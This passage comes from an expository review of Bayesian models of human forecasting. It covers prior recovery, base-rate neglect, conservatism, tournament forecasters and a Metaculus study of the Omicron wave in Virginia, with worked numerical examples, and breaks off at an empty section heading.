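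An important exception occurs when errors of perception grow in proportion to the quantity and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The loss and the prior then cannot be separated, however many noise levels are used. Researchers often use this combination to model how people perceive short time intervals. Straub and colleagues' simulations also used it, but they separated prior from effort because they assumed a squared-error loss from the start. Hahn and colleagues suggest training people on a different spread of intervals, so that their prior changes and the exception no longer applies.

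These theorems do not apply directly to forecasts of duration. Someone who reads that a pharaoh has ruled for 11 years perceives that number without sensory noise, and the theorems exclude losses that are greater for errors in one direction, such as those of a person meeting a train. The underlying idea still applies, because a researcher can change how much the forecaster knows while the prior and response rule stay the same.

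For example, two people might predict a film's takings after one chance encounter with it. A person with a γ of 1.71 who reports the median makes the same prediction for every film as a person with a γ of 3 who reports the mean, so testing more elapsed values doesn't distinguish them. Their predictions do differ when the way they learn about the film changes.

| What the forecaster has to go on | γ = 1.71, median | γ = 3, mean |
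|---|---|---|
| The film is still earning | 2.65 × current figure | 2.00 × current figure |
| One random encounter | 1.50 × current figure | 1.50 × current figure |
| Three independent random encounters | 1.21 × largest figure | 1.25 × largest figure |

For a film that has made $40 million and is still earning, the first person forecasts $106 million and the second $80 million. Their forecasts differ much less for three chance encounters, and ordinary variation between answers could easily hide the difference. The comparison also depends on people recognising how they got the information. If they treat a film they have followed from the start as a chance encounter, the two explanations still can't be told apart.

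### Tests before trusting a recovered prior

The first test is whether the method can recover a prior the researcher already knows. The researcher invents 25 students with a β of 18, simulates five answers from each, and runs the program on the answers as if they were real. Repeating this many times shows how far the estimates usually fall from 18. Straub and colleagues did this with 100 sets of parameters and 60 simulated trials for each, in a case where an exact formula was available. They found that their approximate method recovered the true values just as well as the exact formula.

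Some simulated students should also break the fitting program's assumptions. If students with a β of 18 report medians, they add about 12.5 years, and a program written for random draws will estimate β at near 12.5. A test that used random draws for both the simulation and the fitting would not reveal this error. Simulating some students with power-law priors and others with Erlang priors, with as many answers as the real study will have, shows how often the program picks the wrong family.

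Next, the researcher can fit the model to some of the answers and predict the rest. Adding parameters nearly always improves a model's fit to the answers used to estimate them, but the improvement disappears on new answers if the extra parameters only captured noise. Tauber and Steyvers compared the students' answers with predictions from the recovered priors and from the records, and the two sets of predictions were generally similar. Since they had fitted the recovered priors to those same answers, a fairer comparison would use answers not used in the fitting.

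Which data to leave out of the fit depends on the claim being tested. Leaving out whole people tests whether the recovered prior applies to others like them. Leaving out an elapsed value tests the shape of the prior. For example, a model fitted to the pharaoh forecasts at years 3 and 11 has to predict the forecasts at year 23, where the predictions of the three families in the earlier table range from 28 to 48. Leaving out single answers at random is a weaker test of shape, because other people's answers at the same elapsed value remain in the data.

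Such comparisons do not always identify a best loss function. Straub and colleagues compared seven loss functions on real responses by estimating how well each would predict a response left out of the fitting. For one person, who slid a virtual puck towards a target, they could not tell from the data which loss function was best. For another, who had to press with a given force, the recovered prior changed greatly with the assumed loss function. When that happens, the researcher should report the range of priors, not just the one from the best-fitting model.

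The comparison should include models that are not Bayesian, such as Mozer and colleagues' forecaster with two remembered cases, or a person who simply adds about 12 years to the length of any reign so far. Adding 12 years gives the same forecasts as the median of an Erlang posterior with a β of 17.3, so questions about single encounters can't tell the two apart, however many are asked. Questions about several encounters can. If someone opens three history books at random and finds the same pharaoh in years 4, 7 and 11 of his reign, the Bayesian forecast of its total length falls to about 15 years, while the person who adds 12 to the latest year still forecasts 23.

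## Checking how strongly people use prior information

Fitting a model to forecasts can show what prior people seem to have, but only if researchers assume that people weight the prior and the observation as Bayes' rule requires. If someone has an accurate prior but gives it too little weight, the fitted prior will be too spread out, because a vague prior and an underweighted one have the same effect on a forecast. To tell the two apart, researchers have to know the prior in advance, so they usually state it to participants or let them learn it during the experiment.

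### How much weight the prior deserves

Suppose a homeowner expects a new kitchen to take 45 days, and this prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation (its spread) of 10 days. The builder estimates 60 days. The builder's past errors also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a spread of 10 days. When the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, so is the posterior, and its mean is a weighted average of the two numbers:

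forecast = w × prior mean + (1 − w) × signal

w = (1/σ_prior²) / (1/σ_prior² + 1/σ_signal²)

Here σ (sigma) is a spread and 1/σ² is the precision, so the weight on the prior, w, is the prior's share of the total precision. The homeowner's prior and the builder's estimate both have a precision of 0.01, so each gets half the weight and the forecast is 52.5 days. If the builder's estimate has a spread of 20 days instead, its precision falls to 0.0025, the prior gets 80% of the weight, and the forecast is 48 days.

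| Spread of the builder's errors | Weight on the prior | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.20 | 57 days |
| 10 days | 0.50 | 52.5 days |
| 20 days | 0.80 | 48 days |
| 40 days | 0.94 | 45.9 days |

The mean, median and mode of a bell curve are equal, so it doesn't matter here which of those three response rules people use. But a single answer is still ambiguous, because a homeowner who says 57 days when the builder's spread is 10 days may be neglecting the prior or may believe that the builder is usually within 5 days.

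### Measuring the weights on the prior and the evidence

Psychologists have mostly measured these weights with simpler problems with only two possible answers. Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, describe the classic task, which Ward Edwards and colleagues used in the 1960s. One bag holds 70 red poker chips and 30 blue, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, replacing each before drawing the next. The participant estimates the probability that the chips come from the mostly red bag.

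Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds when there are two hypotheses. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 70/30, or 2.33, and each blue chip divides them by the same number. After three reds and a blue, the odds are 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%.

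Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a regression can estimate how much weight people give to each part:

log posterior odds = (prior coefficient × log prior odds) + (evidence coefficient × log likelihood ratio)

For a Bayesian, both coefficients are 1. An evidence coefficient below 1 means the person moves too little, which psychologists call conservatism. For example, someone who says 70% after three reds and a blue has moved only as far as a Bayesian would after one red chip, so their evidence coefficient is 0.5. An evidence coefficient above 1 means the person over-reacts. A prior coefficient below 1 is base-rate neglect, and at 0 the person ignores the prior. A prior coefficient above 1 means the person relies on the prior too heavily.

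The researcher has to vary both the prior and the evidence to estimate both coefficients. In the task above, the two bags are equally likely at the start, so the log prior odds are zero and the answers contain no information about the prior coefficient. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning covers many experiments of this kind and finds that both coefficients are typically below 1. People can make both errors at once, since each pulls the answer towards 50%.

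### Conservatism with bags of chips

Edwards suspected that people are conservative because they judge the significance of each chip well but combine several chips badly. If so, a computer could do the combining for them. The alternative explanation was that people misjudge the individual chips, in which case a computer would only be combining bad inputs.

The size of the error depended on details that should not matter. Ayton and Pascoe report that participants were less conservative when they revised their answer after each item than when they saw all the items at once, although Bayes' rule gives the same result either way. In another experiment, participants saw people's heights and judged whether these came from a population of men or of women. Conservatism fell to half its usual level, which the experimenters attributed to familiarity with how heights vary.

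Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy argued in 1973 that conservatism might come from a habit that is sensible in everyday life but unsuited to the experiments. Ayton and Pascoe illustrate this with a football supporter waving a blue scarf, which is evidence that the visiting team plays in blue. A second blue scarf adds little, because anyone who had seen the first would expect it. Everyday evidence often overlaps in this way, as repeated looks at the same street protest do. Chips drawn with replacement do not overlap, so a person who discounts them as if they did will appear conservative.

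### Base-rate neglect

In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky reported what looked like the opposite error. In their best-known problem, a taxi is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the taxi was Blue, and tests show the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time.

Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve a Blue taxi, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve a Green taxi, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of them Blue. The taxi is therefore Blue in 12 of the 29 cases (41%) in which the witness calls it Blue. The most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's reliability.

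It is tempting to conclude that people who answer 80% have a prior coefficient of zero, but one problem cannot determine two coefficients.

| Prior coefficient | Evidence coefficient | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 46% |

Someone who gives the prior half its proper weight and over-reacts to the witness can also answer 80%. Someone who gives both the prior and the witness half their proper weight comes close to the right answer, because the two errors mostly cancel.

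Another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments isolates the prior coefficient better. Participants read a short description of a man named Jack, who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and judged the probability that he was an engineer. One group read that he came from a sample of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other read that the sample had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the two groups' odds should differ by a factor of 5.4, however strongly the description suggests an engineer. If the first group says 50%, the second should say 84%. The mean answers were 50% and 55%, which implies a prior coefficient of only about 0.12.

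Doctors made a similar mistake in a study by David Eddy, which Ayton and Pascoe also describe. Eddy asked the doctors to suppose that a patient's lump had a 1% chance of being cancerous before an X-ray, and that the X-ray then indicated cancer. The X-ray detects 79.2% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of harmless lumps. The correct probability of cancer is just under 8%, but most of the doctors estimated about 75%.

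A prior coefficient of zero does not fit that answer very well. The likelihood ratio is 79.2/9.6, or 8.25, so a doctor who ignored the 1% prior and otherwise reasoned correctly would say 89%. The doctors explained that they had taken the chance of cancer given a positive test to be the same as the chance of a positive test given cancer, which is 79.2%. This is a different mistake from giving the prior too little weight. Both mistakes lead to 80% in the taxi problem, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

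Eddy's numbers are also typical of this research. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence comes from problems with very low base rates, high hit rates and few false alarms. Neglecting the base rate causes large errors in such problems. If the patient's initial chance of cancer were 40%, the correct answer after the same test would be 85%, and ignoring the prior would still give 89%. If most everyday problems resembled this second case, a person could always neglect base rates and seldom be far wrong.

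### Why forecasts of everyday events look better

The students in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2006 experiment clearly used prior knowledge, since they treated a pharaoh's years on the throne and a caller's minutes on hold differently. Their answers about films also give a rough idea of how much weight they gave it. Giving a prior half its weight halves the log odds between any two totals, so a power law's γ of 1.71 becomes 0.855. For a film that has made $40 million so far, the median forecast then rises from $60 million (1.5 times the current takings) to $90 million (2.25 times). The students' answers were close to the forecast that gives the prior its full weight.

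This is evidence against neglect only if the students' own prior matched the records. Students who believed in a γ of 3.42 and gave that belief half its weight would also have multiplied by 1.5. Two such errors are unlikely to cancel out on one topic, and even less likely to do so on several, so the 2006 results suggest that people can give prior knowledge roughly its proper weight. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people fail to do this in the problems about taxis and engineers.

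People may neglect stated base rates because they trust their own experience more than what an experimenter tells them. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the engineer problem in 1988, but let participants look at ten slips of paper marked "engineer" or "lawyer" and then draw one from an urn. According to Ayton and Pascoe, these participants used the base rates properly, while others who only read about the sampling still neglected them. Drawing a slip gives a person very little experience of engineers, however, so it may have worked mainly by convincing participants that the description was chosen at random. In the original study, Kahneman and Tversky had written the descriptions to fit the professions rather than drawing them at random, and a participant who suspected this had good reason to discount the stated base rates.

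*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people learn priors from experience. Participants judged what percentage of the dots in a display had a particular colour, and the percentages shown clustered around two values. The prior inferred from their answers followed this distribution, even though they had probably never met one like it before. The task was perceptual and had no comparison group that was told the distribution in words, so the study shows that people can learn a prior by exposure but not that they would have ignored a stated one.

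The format of the question also matters. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave people medical problems like Eddy's with every probability replaced by a count, and asked how many of those who tested positive would have the disease. In this form, Eddy's problem describes 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have cancer. About 8 of those 10 test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy patients. Ayton and Pascoe report that 92% of answers to the reworded problems agreed with Bayes' rule. Later experiments have not always found such a benefit. The 2006 questions avoided the difficulty by neither stating a probability nor asking for one.

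Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, offer a further explanation based on limited computing power and past experience. They propose that people learn a shortcut from problem to answer instead of working out each inference from scratch. Because the shortcut has limited capacity, it becomes accurate for the problems people meet often and less accurate for others. Suppose one homeowner has dealt only with builders whose estimates have a spread of 20 days, and has learned to give the prior 80% of the weight. Another has dealt only with builders whose estimates have a spread of 5 days, and has learned to give the prior 20%. Both then meet a builder whose spread is 10 days, for whom the right forecast is 52.5 days. The first homeowner forecasts 48 days and looks conservative, while the second forecasts 57 and seems to neglect the prior.

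The theory predicts that a researcher can produce either error by changing the problems people practise on, and Dasgupta and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. It can also explain why everyday forecasts are good, since people have encountered many cakes and films but few witnesses with a known error rate. Its weakness is that outside the laboratory nobody has a record of what problems a person has practised on, so almost any error could be attributed to past practice afterwards.

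People can give prior information the wrong weight even in a familiar task. In a second experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, people predicted the final result of football matches from the half-time score. Ayton and Pascoe note that participants relied too much on their opinion of the teams and too little on the score, an error known as conservatism. This task resembles a duration forecast more than the taxi problem does, because people brought their own prior and knew how far the event had progressed. The error's cause is unclear, but the result means the good results of 2006 may not extend to every familiar forecast.

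### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Conservatism also depends on how informative the evidence is. If the bags hold 51 and 49 red chips instead of 70 and 30, a red chip should move a participant only from 50% to 51%. Lawrence Phillips and Edwards found in 1966 that people move too far when the evidence is this weak, but few researchers followed it up. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler looked through the studies of simple two-way problems in Benjamin's review. These included over 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers, and none of the conditions used a signal less than 60% reliable.

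Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people a version of the task with 16 levels of signal reliability. People over-reacted to signals less than 60% reliable and under-reacted to those above about 67%, with no clear error in between. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. On average, the perceived strength was 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the signal's log likelihood ratio. The table applies this formula to a person who starts at 50%.

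| Reliability of the signal (correct answer) | Answer implied by the formula | Evidence coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.91 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 60% | 60.9% | 1.09 |
| 64% | 64.1% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 0.73 |

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how strong a signal is and so adjust their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. This is precision weighting again, applied here to the evidence. People with a vaguer impression of the signal should adjust more, and participants whose perceptions varied more did make larger errors in both directions. Participants who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning also made larger errors in both directions, while practice during the experiment reduced both errors. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

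In a regression on the log likelihood ratio, a person's evidence coefficient therefore varies with the strength of the signals. An experimenter will find conservatism when using only 80% signals and overreaction in the same people when using only 55% signals.

Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio of a piece of real news, so testing the pattern outside the laboratory requires a different method. Augenblick and colleagues compared the movement in forecasts with the resulting reduction in uncertainty. They measured movement by the squared change in the forecast probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p).

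A forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance has an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the next piece of news is equally likely to raise the forecast to 50% or lower it to zero, the squared change is 0.0625 either way. The remaining uncertainty is 0.25 in the first case and zero in the second, an average of 0.125, so it also falls by 0.0625 on average. For a Bayesian, the squared change in the forecast equals the fall in uncertainty on average, whatever the news is. The squared change is larger than the fall in uncertainty when people over-react to news and smaller when they under-react.

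Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. News is usually less informative about a distant outcome than about a close one, so they used the time left as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence. The probabilities implied by prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified when the outcome was far off, but this excess disappeared or reversed close to the outcome, within about two weeks for the options. The high stakes in these markets make it less likely that the laboratory result came from carelessness. But a price combines many traders' beliefs and attitudes to risk, so it cannot show how any one forecaster weighs evidence.

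### Whether tournament forecasters move too much or too little

Forecasting tournaments record how individuals revise their opinions about real events. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who made forecasts alone for the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a four-year tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters gave probabilities for 481 questions about world politics, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date, and could change them at any time. On average, they revised their initial forecast once per question, and the average revision moved the probability by 20 percentage points.

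The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the true outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. They sorted people by how often and how far they changed their forecasts on one half of the questions, then compared their scores on the other half.

| Pattern of revision | Brier score |
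|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

People who made small revisions were already more accurate on their first forecast, and their advantage was much smaller by the last, so their accuracy is not clear evidence that most people over-react. They needed to revise less because their first forecasts were better, just as the homeowner with a precise prior should barely react to the builder. The effects of an hour of training fit this explanation. The training taught forecasters, among other things, to start from the base rate of similar events, and those who took it made revisions about 12% smaller. The smaller revisions accounted for about 29% of the improvement in accuracy.

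Atanasov and colleagues tested whether people revise their forecasts enough by recalculating each person's forecasts with every revision made up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while revisions 20–30% larger made them only 0.3% better. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones. By this test, people under-react, but so slightly that correcting it would hardly improve their forecasts.

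The researchers also compared movement with uncertainty, as in the betting markets, and got the opposite result. Forecasts moved too much on average. The excess was by far the greatest among people who made large revisions, while those who made small ones were close to the Bayesian standard.

Both results can be true of the same person. A forecaster might go from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again before the event happens. The squared changes, including the last step to 100%, add up to 0.31, more than the initial uncertainty of 0.25. Yet making each revision 30% larger would have put the final forecast at 89%, which is more accurate. The simulation result depends on the final forecast, while the movement test also counts revisions that were later reversed. Over-reaction to weak early news and under-reaction to strong late news would produce this combination, although Atanasov and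 colleagues did not measure the strength of the news.

It is also uncertain how much we can learn about forecasting from people's performance with bags of chips. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) included a Bayesian updating task in a set of short tests for picking out good forecasters. Scores on the tests selected by its procedure were closely related to forecasting accuracy. But the set also covers numeracy, pattern-finding and general reasoning, so this relationship could exist even if people weigh priors quite differently in the two settings.

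The average person in the tournament entered the same probability again in 19% of their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who did this more often were slightly less accurate. Timing mattered in 92% of the questions, and in most of those the event had not happened by the deadline. A forecaster who gives a president a 25% chance of losing office within six months, and repeats that figure when two weeks remain, has usually ignored the evidence of five and a half months in which nothing happened.

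## Applying the model to an event as it unfolds

A forecast of a date, like a forecast with a deadline, must account for the time that has passed without the event. Suppose someone forecasts in December that an epidemic will peak on 13 January, and cases are still rising on 12 January. The 2006 experiment could not show whether that person should keep the same forecast, because each student made only one forecast per topic. Orr applied the 2006 model to people who could forecast the same event repeatedly as it unfolded.

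### A tournament during the Omicron wave

Orr used forecasts about the Omicron wave of COVID-19 in Virginia in the winter of 2021–22. They came from the first three rounds of a Metaculus tournament, developed with the state's health department, in which users could predict when cases would peak and change their answer as often as they liked.

| Round | Open for forecasts | Latest date a forecaster could name |
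|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 November to 3 December | 3 February |
| 2 | 3 to 24 December | 25 February |
| 3 | 24 December to 14 January | 18 March |

Orr had to choose a start date for the wave, and picked 29 November 2021 from the shape of the case curve. The seven-day average of new cases peaked on 13 January 2022, so the true total, from start to peak, was 45 days. Graham reports in *Virginia Omicron wave waning, with cases, hospitalization in steep decline* that the average that day was 18,782 cases.

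Forecasters used sliders to shape a probability curve over the possible dates, and could blend up to five curves. Orr took the median of the final curve as the person's forecast. A curve with a median of 13 January, submitted on 20 December, therefore counts as a forecast of 45 days in total, made after 21 days had elapsed. The horizon, the time from forecasting to the date forecast, is 24 days.

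The three rounds produced 471 forecasts from 47 people. Orr dropped those made before 29 November, and two that named a date that had already passed, which left 401 forecasts from 39 people. The median person made three, so at least 340 of the 401 came from the 19 most active people.

The question did not quite match the model. In the first-round version, Metaculus' *When will the highest 7-day average number of daily new cases* (2021), forecasters had to name the date of the highest average reported between 12 November and 4 February, whichever variant caused it. Someone who expected a peak in March could not say so until the third round. The answer also depended on the measure. Metaculus' *When will Virginia's pre-May 2022 peak weekly total* (2021) used weekly totals, and its correct answer was 8 January, five days earlier than the answer for the 7-day average.

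### Recovering a prior for each forecast

Orr wanted to know what prior each forecast implied. The model used the random-encounter likelihood, as in 2006, but Orr had no table of past waves from which to take a prior, so Orr assumed that every prior was a Poisson distribution. This is a standard distribution for counts, applied here to a number of days. Its only parameter, λ (lambda), is its mean, and its standard deviation is always the square root of λ. For example, a Poisson prior with a mean of 50 days has a standard deviation of about 7 days.

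The recovery had four steps.

1. For each mean from 20 to 200 days, draw 1,000 random values from the Poisson distribution and use their frequencies as the prior.
2. Combine each prior with the likelihood for each elapsed time, and record the median of the posterior.
3. Store the results in a three-way table of priors, elapsed times and forecasts.
4. For each real forecast, look up its elapsed time and find the prior that produces the closest match.

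The prior that matches the forecast of 13 January, made on 20 December, has a mean of about 46 days. This is a day more than the forecast total, because the random-encounter likelihood is higher for shorter totals.

A single forecast can identify a prior here only because the Poisson family has one parameter. Orr recovered a separate prior from each forecast to see how much a person's prior appeared to change during the wave, so a person who made 20 forecasts has 20 recovered priors.

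### The prior crash

Orr uses the train passenger, Pat, to explain the main puzzle. Another passenger asks Pat every minute how long the trip will take in total, and Pat always answers 50 minutes. For the model to reproduce these answers, the median of Pat's prior must be 50 minutes when 41 minutes have passed, 44 when 47 have passed, and 32 when 49 have passed. Orr calls this fall the "prior crash".

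The prior's mean falls because the elapsed time rules out shorter trips. At minute 41, a Poisson prior with a mean of 50 loses only its shortest trips, and the forecast is 50. At minute 49, the same prior has lost nearly half its trips. The rest run from 49 minutes to more than 60, with a median of 53. For the forecast to be 50, Pat's prior has to make trips of more than 50 minutes very rare. A Poisson prior with a mean of 32 does so, but it implies that Pat expected a much shorter trip and gave this one only a 0.3% chance of lasting 49 minutes or more.

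Orr finds this paradoxical because nothing outside the train prompts the change. Priors may change, but researchers usually assume that a rapid change has a cause in the environment. In the opposite case, the passenger's prior never changes, so the forecast moves later as the train keeps going. Orr treats a constant forecast and a constant prior as two limits, with real forecasters possibly falling between them.

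### What the forecasters did

The group's average predicted total rose until about halfway through the period, then fell, and rose again at the end. The forecasts were somewhat too late for most of the period, except at the beginning and around 7 January.

For most of the 401 forecasts, the recovered prior was close to the forecast. The two differed substantially only at horizons of less than five days, which occurred near the end of the period. Orr then looked at the six people who had made more than 15 forecasts each. For three of them, the gap between forecast and prior grew to a clear maximum and was smaller from 9 January onwards, probably because they had moved their predicted dates later. Five of the six raised their predicted totals while their horizons stopped shrinking, which means they were moving the predicted peak later as the days passed.

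Orr tentatively suggests that people adapt when their forecast and their prior drift too far apart. The model never compares the two, so if this is right, it leaves out something that people do. Six people is a small sample for this conclusion, and they were not isolated from one another. Metaculus hid other people's forecasts for only the first nine days of each round, then showed the community's median. In the third round the median became visible on 2 January, before most of the short-horizon forecasts were made.

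We may also learn little about people from the five-day threshold. Orr did not report the following calculation, but it uses the same Poisson priors, likelihood and median rule. In it, one forecaster names 13 January every time, and another always has a prior with a mean of 46 days.

| Date of forecast | Elapsed days | Prior mean needed to keep saying 13 January | Forecast from a fixed prior mean of 46 |
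|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | 21 | 46 | 13 January |
| 3 January | 35 | 46 | 13 January |
| 8 January | 40 | 43–44 | 15 January |
| 10 January | 42 | 39–41 | 16 January |
| 11 January | 43 | 34–38 | 16 January |
| 12 January | 44 | 24–34 | 17 January |

The first forecaster was right from the start and never changed the forecast, yet the method recovers a prior that collapses in the last few days. Any short-horizon forecast will show some gap between the forecast and the recovered prior. A Poisson prior with a mean of about 46 has a spread of nearly 7 days, and the elapsed time starts to matter only when the forecast date is within about that distance. The chosen prior therefore sets the threshold, and the informative part is what people did once they were inside it.

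The last rows also show that the method measures the crash imprecisely at its deepest point. On 12 January, any prior mean from 24 to 34 days gives the same forecast. Orr's use of random draws makes the estimate even less precise. In the train example, only about three of the 1,000 values drawn for the prior with a mean of 32 will be 49 or more, so the posterior at minute 49 is calculated from about three values.

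The choice of response rule adds to the uncertainty. Orr defines the model's forecast as the posterior mean, but the recovery table uses the median, and the dates taken from people's curves are also medians. Far from the peak, the choice hardly matters. With one minute left, the few much longer trips pull up the mean, so Pat's prior would have to fall to about 26 minutes instead of 32 to keep the mean at 50.

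The start date affects the size of the gap too. The Omicron variant was first found in Virginia on 9 December, ten days after Orr's starting point, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *UVA COVID-19 Model Weekly Update* (2021), and Graham dates the surge from after 5 December. Counting from 9 December takes ten days off both the elapsed time and the total and leaves the horizon unchanged, but the shorter mean gives a Poisson prior a smaller spread. If someone forecasts 13 January on 11 January, the recovered prior is therefore 5 to 8 days below the forecast with the later start date, compared with 7 to 11 days below with Orr's.

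### How much of the crash comes from the Poisson prior

A Poisson prior centred on 50 minutes cannot be narrow, yet a passenger on a familiar line may well believe that the trip takes 50 minutes, give or take one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2006 model could represent such a belief because the mean and spread of its bell curves could vary separately. Orr describes the model as theirs with a different implementation, but the Poisson prior is the part of that implementation that produces the crash.

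The test gives Pat a fixed bell-curve prior with a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 minute. At minutes 41 and 47, the elapsed time rules out almost none of the prior, and the forecast is 50.0. At minute 49 it rules out about a sixth, and the median of what remains is 50.2. Pat would still answer "50 minutes", and this requires neither a crash nor a change to the prior.

The choice of family can also make the crash far worse. Under the Erlang prior that suited pharaohs' reigns, the forecast always exceeds the elapsed time by 0.693β, and the prior mean is 2β. The table compares the prior mean each family needs for Pat to answer exactly 50. The Poisson figures are Orr's, and the others follow from the two families' formulas.

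| Minutes elapsed | Erlang | Poisson | Bell curve with a spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 26 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 47 | 8.7 | 44 | 50.0 |
| 49 | 2.9 | 32 | 49.7 |

Pat's answers are the same in every column. Whether the prior seems to crash, fall or stay constant depends on the family the researcher picked, so the crash is not a general paradox of the Bayesian model. It shows that a constant forecast is incompatible with a constant, wide prior.

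A narrow prior may not suit the epidemic, since nobody in November could have known the date of the peak to within a day. By 8 January, though, forecasters had seen nearly six weeks of case counts, and some may have been confident that the peak was a few days away. That confidence would have come from the data, not from a general belief about how long waves last. Orr's method can represent it only in the prior, and a Poisson prior can become narrower only by moving to an earlier date.

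The tournament data could help to settle this, because forecasters submitted whole probability curves, although Orr kept only the medians. Suppose that on 11 January someone's median date for the peak was 13 January. If the Poisson account is right, that person thought 11 January was the most probable date and each later day was less probable. If the person simply had a narrow belief, the curve would form a small hump around 13 January. The sliders tended to produce humps, so shape alone would be weak evidence, but the widths of the curves would show how sure people were.

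Another Metaculus study, *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), gives some reason to doubt that people became much surer. It found no evidence that people's prediction intervals narrowed as the horizon shrank. Those forecasts were of a quantity that changes from week to week, whereas the Virginia forecasts were of a date, so the result may not carry over. If Orr's forecasters were equally slow to narrow their curves, a belief with a spread of one day would not describe them either.

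### Why a coherent forecast moves later

In the table of dates above, the fixed-prior forecaster's prediction moves from 13 January to 17 January, although the only new information is that the peak has not come. This drift is a general result that can be derived in three steps. Let S(x) be the prior probability that the total exceeds x.

1. If the event is still going at time t, the probability that it will last beyond some later time x is S(x)/S(t).
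2. The median forecast M is the value of x for which this equals one half, so S(M) = S(t)/2.
3. As t increases, S(t) can fall but never rise. S(M) must fall with it, so M must stay where it is or move later.

The forecast stays the same only until the elapsed time rules out a total duration that the forecaster thought possible. The same argument applies to the random-encounter likelihood if we first divide the prior by the total duration.

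The forecast moves later whenever the event continues, but it shouldn't be moved in advance, because the event may end first. The three trains from the first section are an example. They take 30, 50 and 100 minutes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so a passenger who boards without knowing which train it is should expect 59 minutes on average. There is a 0.3 chance that the trip ends at minute 30. If it doesn't, the expected total rises to 71.4 minutes. The average over both outcomes is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 71.4, which is still 59. The trips that end early offset the increases on those that continue, but an observer who sees only trains still under way will see only the increases.

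Almost all the forecasts in Orr's data were made while the wave was still going, because the last round closed on 14 January, one day after the peak. Forecasters who postponed their dates in early January did what the model requires of someone with a fixed and fairly wide prior. The horizon also changes as Orr describes. For the forecaster with a prior mean of 46, it shrinks by 14 days between 20 December and 3 January, but by only one day, from 6 to 5, between 10 and 12 January.

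This weakens the case for an extra mental process that compares the forecast with the prior. Orr considered the fixed prior as one of the two limits and reports that neither limit appeared, since the recovered priors fell somewhat. But a fixed prior narrower than a Poisson would also produce a partial fall under Orr's method, as would a belief narrowed by new case counts. An adaptive process remains possible, but to show that it exists, a researcher would have to find postponements larger or more sudden than ordinary updating predicts. Calculating what ordinary updating predicts requires a better estimate of each person's spread than the medians provide.

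### A likelihood for people who watch throughout

Metaculus users followed the Omicron wave, and many returned to it several times. They did not come across it at a random moment, so the still-going likelihood seems the better choice. Carlton Caves defended the same choice in a second paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2008), for any prior that counts events as they occur.

The two likelihoods can give very different forecasts, but with a Poisson prior their forecasts are nearly the same, because dividing a Poisson distribution by the total gives almost the same curve as lowering its mean by one day. The forecast of 13 January made on 20 December implies a prior mean of about 45 days with the still-going likelihood and 46 with the random-encounter likelihood. At minute 49 of Pat's trip, switching likelihoods shifts the range of priors that fit an answer of 50 by less than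 a minute. So although Orr's choice of likelihood is hard to justify, changing it would not remove the crash or have much effect on the other results.

Successive looks at one epidemic count as a single observation, as they do for the street protest, and Orr treats them that way. In the model, looking again can therefore never make the forecast date earlier.

A more serious problem is that both likelihoods rule out a peak that has already passed. On 12 January, a sensible person might have given some probability to a peak on the 10th, especially because the state's counts could still be corrected. Someone following the counts needs a likelihood that gives the probability of the whole case curve so far for each possible peak date, which can't be calculated from elapsed time alone.

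### Forecasts and case counts

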